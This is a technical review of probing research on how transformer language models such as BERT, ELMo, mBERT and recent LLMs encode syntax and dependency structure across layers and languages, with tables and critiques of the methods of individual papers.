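Most evidence about syntax in transformer layers comes from probes without a bottleneck. The best-known early result is from Tenney and colleagues, who probed BERT for a range of tasks in 2019. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) recount in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* that the most predictive layers followed the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

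Tenney and colleagues placed each task with a measure that they called the expected layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which builds on it, gives the definition. A probe receives a weighted mix of all the layers from 0 to ℓ and gets a score S(ℓ). In a model with L layers, the expected layer is

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))

where the sum runs from layer 1 to layer L. It is the average layer number, with each layer weighted by how much it improves the score. If a three-layer model scores 60, 75, 84 and 90 at layers 0 to 3, the gains are 15, 9 and 6, and the expected layer is 51/30, or 1.7. Yet the highest score is at layer 3. The expected layer describes where a property becomes available, which can be well before the point where a probe reads it best.

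The choice of baseline also matters, because a probe's score can fall as word identity fades with depth, even if information about context remains. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the probe layer 0 as well. Hewitt and colleagues found that conditional probing reduced ELMo layer 1's lead over layer 2 from 0.18 to 0.13 bits for dependency relations, and from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for parts of speech.

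In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the standard comparison suggests that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. The conditional comparison shows that only the information already in layer 0 decays, while the information added by context lasts much deeper into the model. Conditioning also makes the layers more alike for dependency relations, but the overall trend stays the same. It makes no difference for named entities and sentiment.

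Context also looks far more important here than in the VIB scores. ELMo's layer 2 provides 0.87 bits of information about a word's relation beyond what layer 0 provides, close to the 1 bit from layer 1. Unlike Li and Eisner's parser, a linear probe can't reconstruct the context.

Kunz and Kuhlmann changed the baseline again, comparing each layer with the one just before it. They trained one probe on layers i and i − 1 together and another on layer i − 1 alone, and took the difference in accuracy as the information that layer i adds. They applied this to seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language, using small neural probes and 1,000 UD sentences per language.

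The tasks were to predict a word's part of speech, the position of its head, and the position of its head's head. For parts of speech, words that had their most frequent tag were scored separately from words that didn't, such as "play" used as a noun if it is more often a verb. The table gives the best layer of the English model by three measures.

| Property | Highest accuracy | Most information beyond layer 0 | Largest gain over the previous layer |
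|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, most frequent tag | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Part of speech, other tag | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Head | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Head's head | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The best layer for the most common tags is 1, 4 or 10, depending on the measure. For heads, the best layer averages 6.1 across the seven models by accuracy, but 2.1 by gain. The first three layers account for 67% of all the gains for heads and 61% for heads of heads.

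These shares may understate the role of the early layers. The calculation adds up gains but sets losses to zero, so random variation in the later layers counts as a gain whenever it is positive. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most helpful features are surprisingly shallow. This is plausible because most words are close to their heads, and one layer of attention is enough to bring in information about neighbouring words.

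Their results also complicate the findings from RoBERTa. If context-dependent information lasts longest, accuracy on the less frequent tags should fall most slowly in the deep layers. In English and most of the other models, it fell faster than accuracy on the usual tags. Context may still contribute in deep layers, but the less frequent tags don't appear to be the reason.

### Phrases before clauses

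The best layer also varies with the part of the tree. *Derivational Probing* separates the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside the phrases that depend on the verb. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link between "received" and "reviews" is in the first group, and the link between "positive" and "reviews" is in the second.

The researchers trained structural probes on mixes of BERT's layers, using 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences with trees from an automatic parser. They then calculated the expected layer for each part of the tree. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, and in all four sentence types, the links to the main verb had the highest expected layer. BERT therefore appears to build phrases first and join them into a clause later.

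In GPT-2, by contrast, which processes text from left to right, the expected layers for phrases and clauses were close together in both sizes tested. This suggests that the model builds them in parallel.

The order in BERT may have a simpler explanation. Links inside phrases tend to be short, while the link from a verb to its subject or object often spans several words. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes do much worse on long links. If long links improved gradually across layers, the same pattern would appear even if BERT had no special order for phrases and clauses. Comparing short verb links with links of the same length inside phrases could separate the two explanations.

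The researchers also tested whether the timing affects the model's grammar. They used sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the subject is plural but the noun nearest before the verb is singular. BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In the failures, BERT-base tended to form the main verb's links too early, and BERT-large too late. This would fit an ideal range of layers for joining the clause, but the evidence is only 16 errors from BERT-base and 17 from BERT-large, and the two models' timing was off in opposite directions.

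### Bidirectional and left-to-right models

In a left-to-right model, a word's vector cannot contain anything about later words. In "She watched the bird", the vector for "She" therefore cannot identify that word's head, "watched", at any layer. The vector for "watched" draws on both words, so it can identify "watched" as the head of "She". A probe that predicts the head's position from the dependent's own vector, like Kunz and Kuhlmann's, would miss structure that a probe comparing pairs of words could find.

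Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2026), in *FlowNIB*, compare the two kinds of model by estimating the information in each layer. For a layer's vectors Z, they estimate both I(X;Z), the information about the input X, and I(Z;Y), the information about a label Y. Their slides set out the steps:

1. Fine-tune the language model on a labelled dataset.
2. Store the vectors from every layer.
3. Train small networks, called critics, to estimate how strongly the vectors depend on the inputs and the labels.
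4. Shift the weight of the training loss gradually from the inputs to the labels.
5. Choose the point in training that gives the best combination of the two estimates.

The loss is

L(t) = −[α(t) Î(X;Z) + (1 − α(t)) Î(Z;Y)]

where Î is an estimate and α falls from 1 to 0. Despite the name, nothing here penalizes information as the VIB loss does. Both terms reward a higher estimate, and only their relative weight changes.

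In their results, the bidirectional models carry more information about both inputs and labels than the left-to-right models. The average estimates of I(X;Z) on the slides round to 4 for RoBERTa and two versions of DeBERTa, and to 3 or 4 for the left-to-right models. The bidirectional models also do better on the tasks. DeBERTa-v3-Base, with 184 million parameters, averages 81.5% on classification, compared with 76.6% for MobileLLM-600M, which is more than three times as large.

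Kowsher and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If a bidirectional representation consists of a forward part and a backward part, it must contain at least as much information as the forward part alone. But the two amounts can be equal. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a left-to-right transformer almost surely gives every text its own vector, so that vector already contains all the information about the input, and a backward part can't add any. The estimates must therefore reflect how easily the critics can extract the information, which makes them closer to usable information than to mutual information.

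The estimates are also hard to compare across layers because of how they are scaled. An earlier version of the work, *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (2025), divides them by the vectors' effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary appreciably. The slides give effective dimensions from 8.73 down to 1.98 for DeBERTa-Large. A layer whose estimate is divided by a much smaller number can have a higher result than another layer without containing more information.

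The slides are also inconsistent about whether each layer has two critics or one that supplies both estimates. This matters because Kowsher and colleagues rely on the shared critic to make the values comparable.

The method reveals little about syntax. The labels are for tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase, and the models were fine-tuned on these labels first, so their layers may no longer resemble those of the original model. The models also differ in ways other than reading direction, such as size. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) also estimates mutual information at each layer, but its design is cleaner for this purpose because it keeps the data and architecture fixed and varies only the training objective.

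### Larger and newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) extended layer-by-layer probing to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The probes tested for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, a linear probe identified the inflection with about 0.9 to 1.0 accuracy at every depth. Accuracy on the base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and declined through the layers, most steeply in BERT and DeBERTa.

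ELMo shows a similar pattern under compression, with the stem harder to recover from the layer-2 codes than from the layer-1 codes. In both cases, grammatical information seems to persist into later layers better than word identity does. But there are far more base forms than inflections to choose from, and Li and Subramani acknowledge that this added difficulty could explain part of the difference. Probes for the base form also did about as well on a control task with random labels as on the real task, so even the high accuracy in early layers may depend heavily on memorized words.

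Inflection is also only a small part of syntax. A probe can often recognize a plural from the word's ending, without any information about which verb the noun belongs to. Probes can read inflection from every layer, but that doesn't show they can read dependency relations from every layer.

Knowing which layers hold dependency relations might not let us predict a model's grammatical ability. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues compared 32 open models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* and found that the accuracy of syntax probes did not explain how well the models did on targeted tests of grammar.

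No one seems to have published a VIB parsing probe of a recent large language model. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues use a VIB probe on vision-language models to detect hallucinations, and Liu and colleagues extract dependency trees from large models' attention scores without a bottleneck.

Applying Li and Eisner's method to a 32-layer model would be feasible but slow. Testing eight values of β at each layer would require 256 training runs per language, or about 15 days on one GPU at the speed they report for ELMo. Vectors larger than ELMo's would take longer.

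The probe's encoder would also need each input dimension rescaled before training. Li and Subramani found activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama. Inputs that large could saturate the encoder's tanh units and outweigh the other dimensions. Rescaling would prevent this without changing the information in the vectors.

A bilinear parser would be better than the BiLSTM parser for comparing layers. With the BiLSTM, the early layers of a large model would probably score almost as well as the later ones, as they do in ELMo.

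## What do dependency probes find across languages?

Li and Eisner tested the VIB probe in nine languages, but each language had its own ELMo model. Eight of those models came from a single collection. Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues also used models from that collection in *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders* (2019), and they call "multilingual" a misnomer for it because each model handles only one language.

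The nine results show that the method works in languages with quite different grammars. They can't establish whether the models encode grammar in the same way across those languages, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. Even if the French and Russian models both marked subjects, there would be no reason to expect the same directions in both.

Finding shared structure requires a single model trained on many languages. Most of this work uses multilingual BERT (mBERT), which has 12 layers, uses vectors of 768 numbers, and was trained on text in 104 languages. Such a model could encode each language's grammar in separate directions in its vector space, or use the same directions for all of them. Researchers can check which by training a probe on one language and testing it on another.

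### Reading a tree from distances

The usual tool for this is the structural probe, which comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It multiplies every word's vector h by one learned matrix B and measures the squared distance between the results:

d(i, j) = ‖B h_i − B h_j‖²

Training adjusts B to bring this number as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j in the dependency tree. In "She watched the bird with binoculars", "She" should be at a distance of 1 from "watched", 2 from "bird" and 3 from "the".

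The probe squares the distance because plain distances cannot fit a tree that branches. "She", "bird" and "binoculars" are each one link from "watched" and two links from each other. With plain distances, "watched" would have to be halfway between "She" and "bird", and also halfway between "She" and "binoculars", which would put "bird" and "binoculars" in the same place. Squared distances avoid this. Each link can have its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word can be placed by moving one unit in the direction of each link on its path from the root. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words then equals the number of links between them.

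The tree built from these distances has no arrows or labels, so its score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links it contains. A second score measures the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances for all pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning also trained a map under which a vector's squared length gives the word's depth in the tree. They found both kinds of map for ELMo and BERT, but not for their baselines.

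A structural probe has no recurrent network, so it can't reconstruct a sentence's context by itself as the VIB parser can. But it has the bias towards nearby words that Diego-Simón and colleagues measured.

### A probe trained on other languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on mBERT in 11 languages and tested each probe on the other ten. They compared the results with two baselines. One links each word to the next, so its UUAS is the share of true links that join neighbouring words. The other is a probe on a copy of mBERT with its attention layers reset to random weights.

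The table gives UUAS in percent. The last column is the gain of a probe trained on the ten other languages divided by the gain of a probe trained on the language itself. Both gains are measured from the better baseline.

| Test language | Better baseline | Trained on the same language | Trained on the best other language | Trained on all ten others | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 53.0 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 86% |
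| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 85% |
| Spanish | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 83% |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 74.4 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 82% |
| Czech | 57.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 78% |
| French | 61.2 | 81.3 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 76% |
| Finnish | 54.9 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 74% |
| German | 55.2 | 83.4 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 70% |
| Farsi | 52.6 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 59% |
| English | 57.4 | 80.1 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 51% |
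| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 32% |
| **Average** | **54.9** | **76.8** | **68.5** | **70.4** | **70%** |

A probe trained without any Latvian trees achieves 86% of the gain of a probe trained on Latvian. This is good evidence that mBERT encodes some of the syntax of different languages along the same directions. The equivalent figure for Chinese is only a third.

Chi and colleagues write that the subspaces transfer across all 11 languages, but this depends on choosing a good source language. The probe trained on Arabic scores below the better baseline in six of the other ten languages, and the one trained on Chinese does so in seven. The Arabic probe does better on the correlation of distances, beating the baselines in every language except Chinese. It seems to capture roughly how far apart words are in the tree, but not precisely enough to identify the links.

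They also measured the overlap between the subspaces directly, using the mean principal angle. To calculate it, they paired the closest directions in two subspaces, then the next closest at right angles to those, and so on, and averaged the angles between the pairs. The mean is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones. It ranged from 54° between French and Spanish to 62° between Czech and Chinese.

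Chi and colleagues don't say what angle to expect by chance. If the subspaces have 128 dimensions, random subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would be about 69° apart on average, so the overlap is real but moderate. The chance figure should perhaps be lower, because mBERT's vectors vary more in some directions than others, and any two probes may rely more on those directions. But the angle between two probes trained on the same language from different random starting weights might also be well above 0°.

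Languages with closer subspaces also transfer better. The rank correlation between subspace closeness and transfer averages 0.78 for UUAS and 0.82 for distances. According to the appendix, though, these rankings include each language's match with itself, which has an angle of zero and normally the best score. Excluding these self-matches would lower the averages to about 0.71 and 0.76.

### Relations that the probe was not trained to find

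A structural probe is trained without relation labels, so Chi and colleagues looked at whether it distinguishes the relations anyway. For each dependency link, they subtracted the dependent's transformed vector from the head's and plotted the differences in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that puts similar vectors close together.

The links formed clusters that mostly matched UD's relations, and the same relation in different languages tended to share a cluster. Subjects were separate from direct objects, for example. Some of the clusters departed from UD:

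- Adjectives before the noun were separate from adjectives after it, although UD gives both the same label.
- Determiners divided into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives.
- Obliques, such as "with binoculars", were grouped with subjects near the start of a sentence and with objects elsewhere.

Many linguists would make the split between articles and possessives, but the treatment of obliques looks more like an effect of word order.

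This evidence is weaker than the transfer scores because Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye. When they plotted the same differences with PCA instead of t-SNE, they found no clear pattern. The main clusters also appeared when they used PCA instead of the probe's map before t-SNE, so finding them doesn't require a syntactic subspace. The subspace did make the clusters cleaner, since without it subjects overlapped with objects and adjectives after the noun split up by language.

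Chi and colleagues contrast their clusters with those from Li and Eisner's VIB probe, which they mistakenly describe as trained directly on part-of-speech tags. Its training does include relation labels, so clusters that matched UD relations would be less surprising with the VIB probe than with a structural probe.

### Adding arrows and labels

Unlike LAS, UUAS doesn't measure the direction or label of each link. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, added both with a probe called DepProbe, which has two matrices. B maps each vector to 128 dimensions and is trained on distances, like a structural probe. L scores each of UD's 37 relations, and a softmax turns these scores into the probabilities that a word has each relation to its head.

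DepProbe builds a tree as follows:

1. Make the word with the highest probability of being the root the start of the tree.
2. Find the word outside the tree that is closest to any word inside it, and attach it there.
3. Give the new word its most probable relation other than root.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every word is in the tree.

Every link points away from the root, so choosing the wrong root reverses some of them. If the probe chose "bird" as the root of "She watched the bird with binoculars" but found every link, "watched" would become a dependent of "bird". Both words would have the wrong head, so the UAS would be 4 out of 6 even though the UUAS was perfect.

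DepProbe's two matrices have 768 × (128 + 37), or about 127,000, weights. The full parser used for comparison has 183 million because it combines Dozat and Manning's parser with mBERT, all of which is fine-tuned. Its score therefore reflects what mBERT can learn about parsing from a treebank, whereas DepProbe's reflects what a linear map can extract from mBERT's vectors without fine-tuning.

The table gives averages over 13 languages. In the transfer columns, the training and test languages differ.

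| | LAS, same language | UAS, same language | LAS, transfer | UAS, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepProbe | 60 | 67 | 22 | 38 |
| Full parser | 88 | 91 | 35 | 52 |

DepProbe comes closest to the full parser on relations that involve a small set of words, such as determiners and case markers. The copula relation covers linking verbs like "is". DepProbe's accuracy on it is 85% in English, where the word is nearly always a form of "be", and 65% in Japanese, where more words can fill the role. DepProbe therefore relies partly on word identity. It must also use some information about context, because it recognizes many subjects, and almost any noun can be a subject.

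Transfer looks much worse here than in Chi and colleagues' results, partly because these averages include every pair of languages, however badly matched. For example, a full parser trained on Arabic has a LAS of 8 on Japanese, compared with 93 for one trained on Japanese. Directions and labels are also harder to transfer than links alone, so the languages appear to share less grammar when the score includes them.

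A parser can also transfer poorly between languages whose vectors have something in common, because it can learn that objects follow verbs and then fail in a language where objects come first. A VIB probe could separate differences in word order from differences in the vectors. One would train the encoder on mBERT's vectors for Spanish, freeze it, and train a new parser on the codes it produces for Arabic. If the Arabic LAS was nearly as high as with an encoder trained on Arabic at the same rate, parsing the two languages would require much the same information from mBERT, even though their word order differs.

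### Choosing a treebank to train on

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues wanted to use DepProbe to choose which other language to train a parser on when the target language has no treebank. Testing each candidate language takes about two hours with a full parser but 15 minutes with DepProbe.

Across all 169 combinations of training and test language, DepProbe's LAS had a correlation of 0.97 with the full parser's. Their rank correlation implies that the probe and the parser put two source treebanks in the same order 94% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. In the abstract, the 94% is given as how often the probe identifies the best source treebank, which is a stronger claim because finding the best of a dozen candidates is harder than choosing between two.

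By the same measure, comparing the languages' typological features, which requires no language model, is right 86% of the time. The 169 combinations also include each language paired with itself, where both the probe and the parser do well, which makes the ranking easier to predict.

An earlier directed probe by Kulmizev and colleagues uses each word's depth in the tree to find the direction of links, and doesn't label them. Its UAS within a language was 3 points higher than DepProbe's, but it predicted the full parser's transfer results less well. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the probes' subspaces across languages. Overlap between the relation subspaces had a correlation of 0.73 with the parser's transfer LAS, compared with 0.68 for distances and 0.62 for depth. Similar encoding of relations therefore seems to matter more for transfer than similar encoding of depth.

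### Choosing a language model, and the RemBERT exception

In a second paper, *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) used DepProbe to choose between language models. They compared 46 combinations of model and language, covering nine languages, three multilingual models, and one to three models made for each language. DepProbe and the fully trained parser ranked pairs of combinations in the same order 79% of the time.

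This result is also about pairs, some of which compare different languages. A more practical test is whether the model DepProbe scores highest for each language gives the best parser. The detailed scores show that it does in only two of the nine languages, Arabic and Finnish, and in Finnish it ties with another model. But the loss from choosing the probe's top model is small, averaging 0.6 points of LAS and never exceeding 1.4. The largest loss is in Chinese, where the probe's top model, mBERT, gives the worst parser of the six.

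Most of the errors come from RemBERT, a multilingual model with 32 layers. DepProbe nearly always ranks it last, yet after fine-tuning, RemBERT gives the best parser in four of the nine languages. Without RemBERT, the agreement rises from 79% to 89%, though dropping a model after finding that it doesn't fit makes the higher figure less convincing.

To find out why, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also trained the full parser on top of frozen models. The table shows LAS on development data.

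| Language | mBERT: DepProbe | mBERT: parser, frozen | mBERT: parser, fine-tuned | RemBERT: DepProbe | RemBERT: parser, frozen | RemBERT: parser, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.5 | 74 | 90.0 | 41.6 | 56 | 92.2 |
| Russian | 60.7 | 68 | 89.1 | 26.0 | 49 | 90.8 |
| Hebrew | 60.2 | 69 | 86.7 | 11.6 | 52 | 90.5 |
| Swedish | 55.5 | 65 | 87.5 | 31.7 | 43 | 91.3 |
| Arabic | 54.8 | 65 | 83.5 | 20.7 | 58 | 85.4 |
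| Finnish | 54.5 | 65 | 89.1 | 30.8 | 52 | 93.1 |
| Chinese | 49.1 | 58 | 84.6 | 5.2 | 39 | 85.3 |
| Korean | 46.6 | 58 | 83.8 | 15.9 | 46 | 86.1 |
| Ancient Greek | 41.6 | 46 | 73.1 | 15.3 | 54 | 87.7 |
| **Average** | **54.2** | **63** | **85.3** | **22.1** | **50** | **89.2** |

RemBERT still scores lower than mBERT in most languages when both are frozen. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that RemBERT contains less information about dependencies, and that the probe's linearity isn't what limits its scores.

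On average, RemBERT is 32 points behind mBERT with DepProbe but only 13 behind with the nonlinear parser. In Ancient Greek, it goes from 26 points behind to 8 ahead. Because the stronger decoder removes more than half of the average gap, much of the information RemBERT appears to lack must be present in a form that linear maps can't recover. Comparing models with a linear probe can therefore make a model seem to lack grammatical information that it encodes nonlinearly.

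RemBERT differs from the other models in several ways. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suspect the important difference is that RemBERT has separate input and output embeddings, while most of the others use the same embeddings for both. But results from one model aren't enough to tell which difference matters.

### Shared grammar in single dimensions

Structural probes test for shared directions, which can combine all 768 of mBERT's dimensions. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, asked whether different languages also use the same individual dimensions. They probed for features such as number, gender and tense, not dependency trees.

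The difficulty is that 768 dimensions have 2^768 subsets. Even adding one dimension at a time and keeping the most helpful would take more than 37,000 probes to find the best 50. Stańczak and colleagues instead train one linear classifier on randomly chosen subsets C, setting the other dimensions to zero, so that it learns to cope with any subset. For a feature value π and a vector h, they maximize

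E[ln p(π, C | h)] + H(q)

where q is a learned distribution over subsets, the average is over subsets drawn from q, and H(q) is its entropy. This is a lower bound on the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct value when all subsets are taken into account. It is variational in the same sense as the VIB loss, but a VIB probe blurs information with noise, while this one hides whole dimensions.

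They used the trained classifier to select the 30 most informative dimensions for each feature in each language. For grammatical number, the selections for Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic overlapped significantly. Two random sets of 30 would share only about one dimension.

Overlap in single dimensions is stronger evidence of sharing between languages than overlap between subspaces, because two languages could share a subspace without relying on the same coordinates. However, the overlap in single dimensions was clearest for number, and features like number are easier to infer from a word's form than its position in a dependency tree is.

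The information is also spread across many dimensions. A random set of 50 dimensions removed 18% of the classifier's uncertainty about a feature on average, and a random set of 250 removed 54%. For gender, the classifier needed more dimensions in Russian and Polish, which have three genders, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two.

### Differences between treebanks

Chinese has the lowest score in Chi and colleagues' table and the lowest LAS of the nine languages with the uncompressed ELMo vectors. Language models may represent Chinese syntax badly, but there are several other possible explanations.

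All of these studies used the same Chinese treebank, so anything unusual about its annotation would affect every result. It is one of the smallest, with about 5,000 sentences. Chinese is also written without spaces, so the annotators had to decide where words begin and end, and a language model may divide the text differently. Li and Eisner mention a similar risk for all nine languages, since UD may not divide text into words the same way as ELMo's training data.

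Treebank size alone explains little in the DepProbe results. Ancient Greek has the largest of the nine treebanks, with 17,100 sentences, but the lowest score with mBERT, 41.6, while Russian scores 60.7 with only 5,000 sentences. Replacing mBERT with a model made for Ancient Greek raises that language's score to 60.0, so the language model's training text matters at least as much as the number of parsed sentences.

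Word order also affects the scores. Neighbouring words account for 57% of the links in the Arabic treebank but only 42% in the English one, so a probe that merely favoured neighbours would score higher in Arabic. The in-language probe's raw UUAS is 7 points higher in English than in Arabic, but its gain over a baseline that links each word to the next is 23 points larger in English.

The choice of score can change a comparison between languages. Chi and colleagues found that UUAS was 9.3 points higher for the five high-resource European languages in their study (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish) than for the rest. The correlation of distances was only 0.04 higher for the five, and the improvement over the baselines was slightly smaller for them than for the others.

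Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out. mBERT splits words from every language into pieces from a single list, so related languages may share many pieces, and a probe could transfer between them for that reason. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from shared grammar for every pair of languages, though some transfer remains between languages that share very few pieces.

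Chi and colleagues tested one difference in word order directly. They trained probes on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun or nearly all after it, then tested them on French, which does both. The unfamiliar order made no difference. Probes trained on adjective-first languages found 84% of the French adjectives that precede the noun and 86% of those that follow it. But an adjective is usually next to its noun in either position, so a bias towards nearby words could produce the same result.

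A fairer comparison would use translations of the same sentences, training sets of equal size, and several training runs per language. It would also report each language's gain over its own baselines.

### Other ways to draw the tree

Probe scores depend on the annotation scheme. UD makes "with" depend on "binoculars", but in a scheme where prepositions head their phrases, "binoculars" depends on "with". The distance from "watched" to "binoculars" is then 2 instead of 1, and a structural probe trained on those trees would learn a different map. A low score can therefore mean that a model's vectors fit another scheme better. The choice of scheme can also change how languages rank, since they differ in how often they use function words.

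A model may also encode distinctions that UD's trees omit. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for phases, a concept from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. A phase is a section of a sentence that the grammar completes and then largely closes to further operations. They trained structural probes on English UD trees for 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and applied them to sets of three questions:

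- The bare question is "What did she see him eat?", where the last verb has neither tense nor "to".
- The infinitival question has "to" before that verb, as in "What did she expect him to eat?"
- The finite question puts the verb in the past tense, as in "What did she think he ate?"

In Chen and Chin's analysis, the subject of the last verb ("him" or "he") is one link from that verb in all three questions. But at most layers in all 13 models, the probe's distance between the two words was shorter in the finite question than in the bare one, and longer in the infinitival one. The differences were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, on distances of around 2 or 3.

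Chen and Chin offer phases as one possible explanation for this. In the infinitival question, the edge of a phase separates the subject from the verb. The finite question has that edge too, but a further phase contains both words and would bring their vectors closer together. This explanation assumes that words in the same completed phase have similar vectors, which is not part of phase theory.

UD's annotation rules may provide a simpler explanation. The guidelines generally treat "him" in "expect him to eat" as the object of "expect", which puts it two links from "eat". "He" in "think he ate" is only one link from "ate". If the training treebank treats the bare question like the infinitival one, a probe that had learned UD correctly would put the words closest together in the finite question. The extra word "to" could then explain why the distance is greater in the infinitival question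 than in the bare one.

Chen and Chin's check on the distances doesn't rule this out, because it used an automatic parser with a different annotation scheme. They mention the alternative analysis and reply that the distance only has to be the same in all three questions. But under that analysis the distance would differ between the questions, because "he" can't be the object of "think".

They also replaced the vector of a verb like "expect" with that of a verb like "think", and vice versa, without changing the words of the question. In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between the subject and the last verb changed as predicted in both directions. This rules out the word "to" as the cause of the shift, but not the UD explanation, since the swap may also change whether the model represents "him" as the object of the earlier verb.

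The distance between "what" and the embedded subject is better evidence for phases. Under the alternative UD analysis, this distance should be larger in the infinitival question (three links) than in the finite one (two links). In all 13 models, it was larger in the finite question, as the phase account predicts.

All of the questions are in English and depend on English verb classes and pronoun forms. Matsuda and Asahara's fine-tuning study covers many more languages, but it measures what OLMo-2 can learn to parse, not what its frozen vectors contain. Chen and Chin suggest testing other languages, such as those in which the finite verb moves to second position, where word order gives more direct evidence of where a phase ends.
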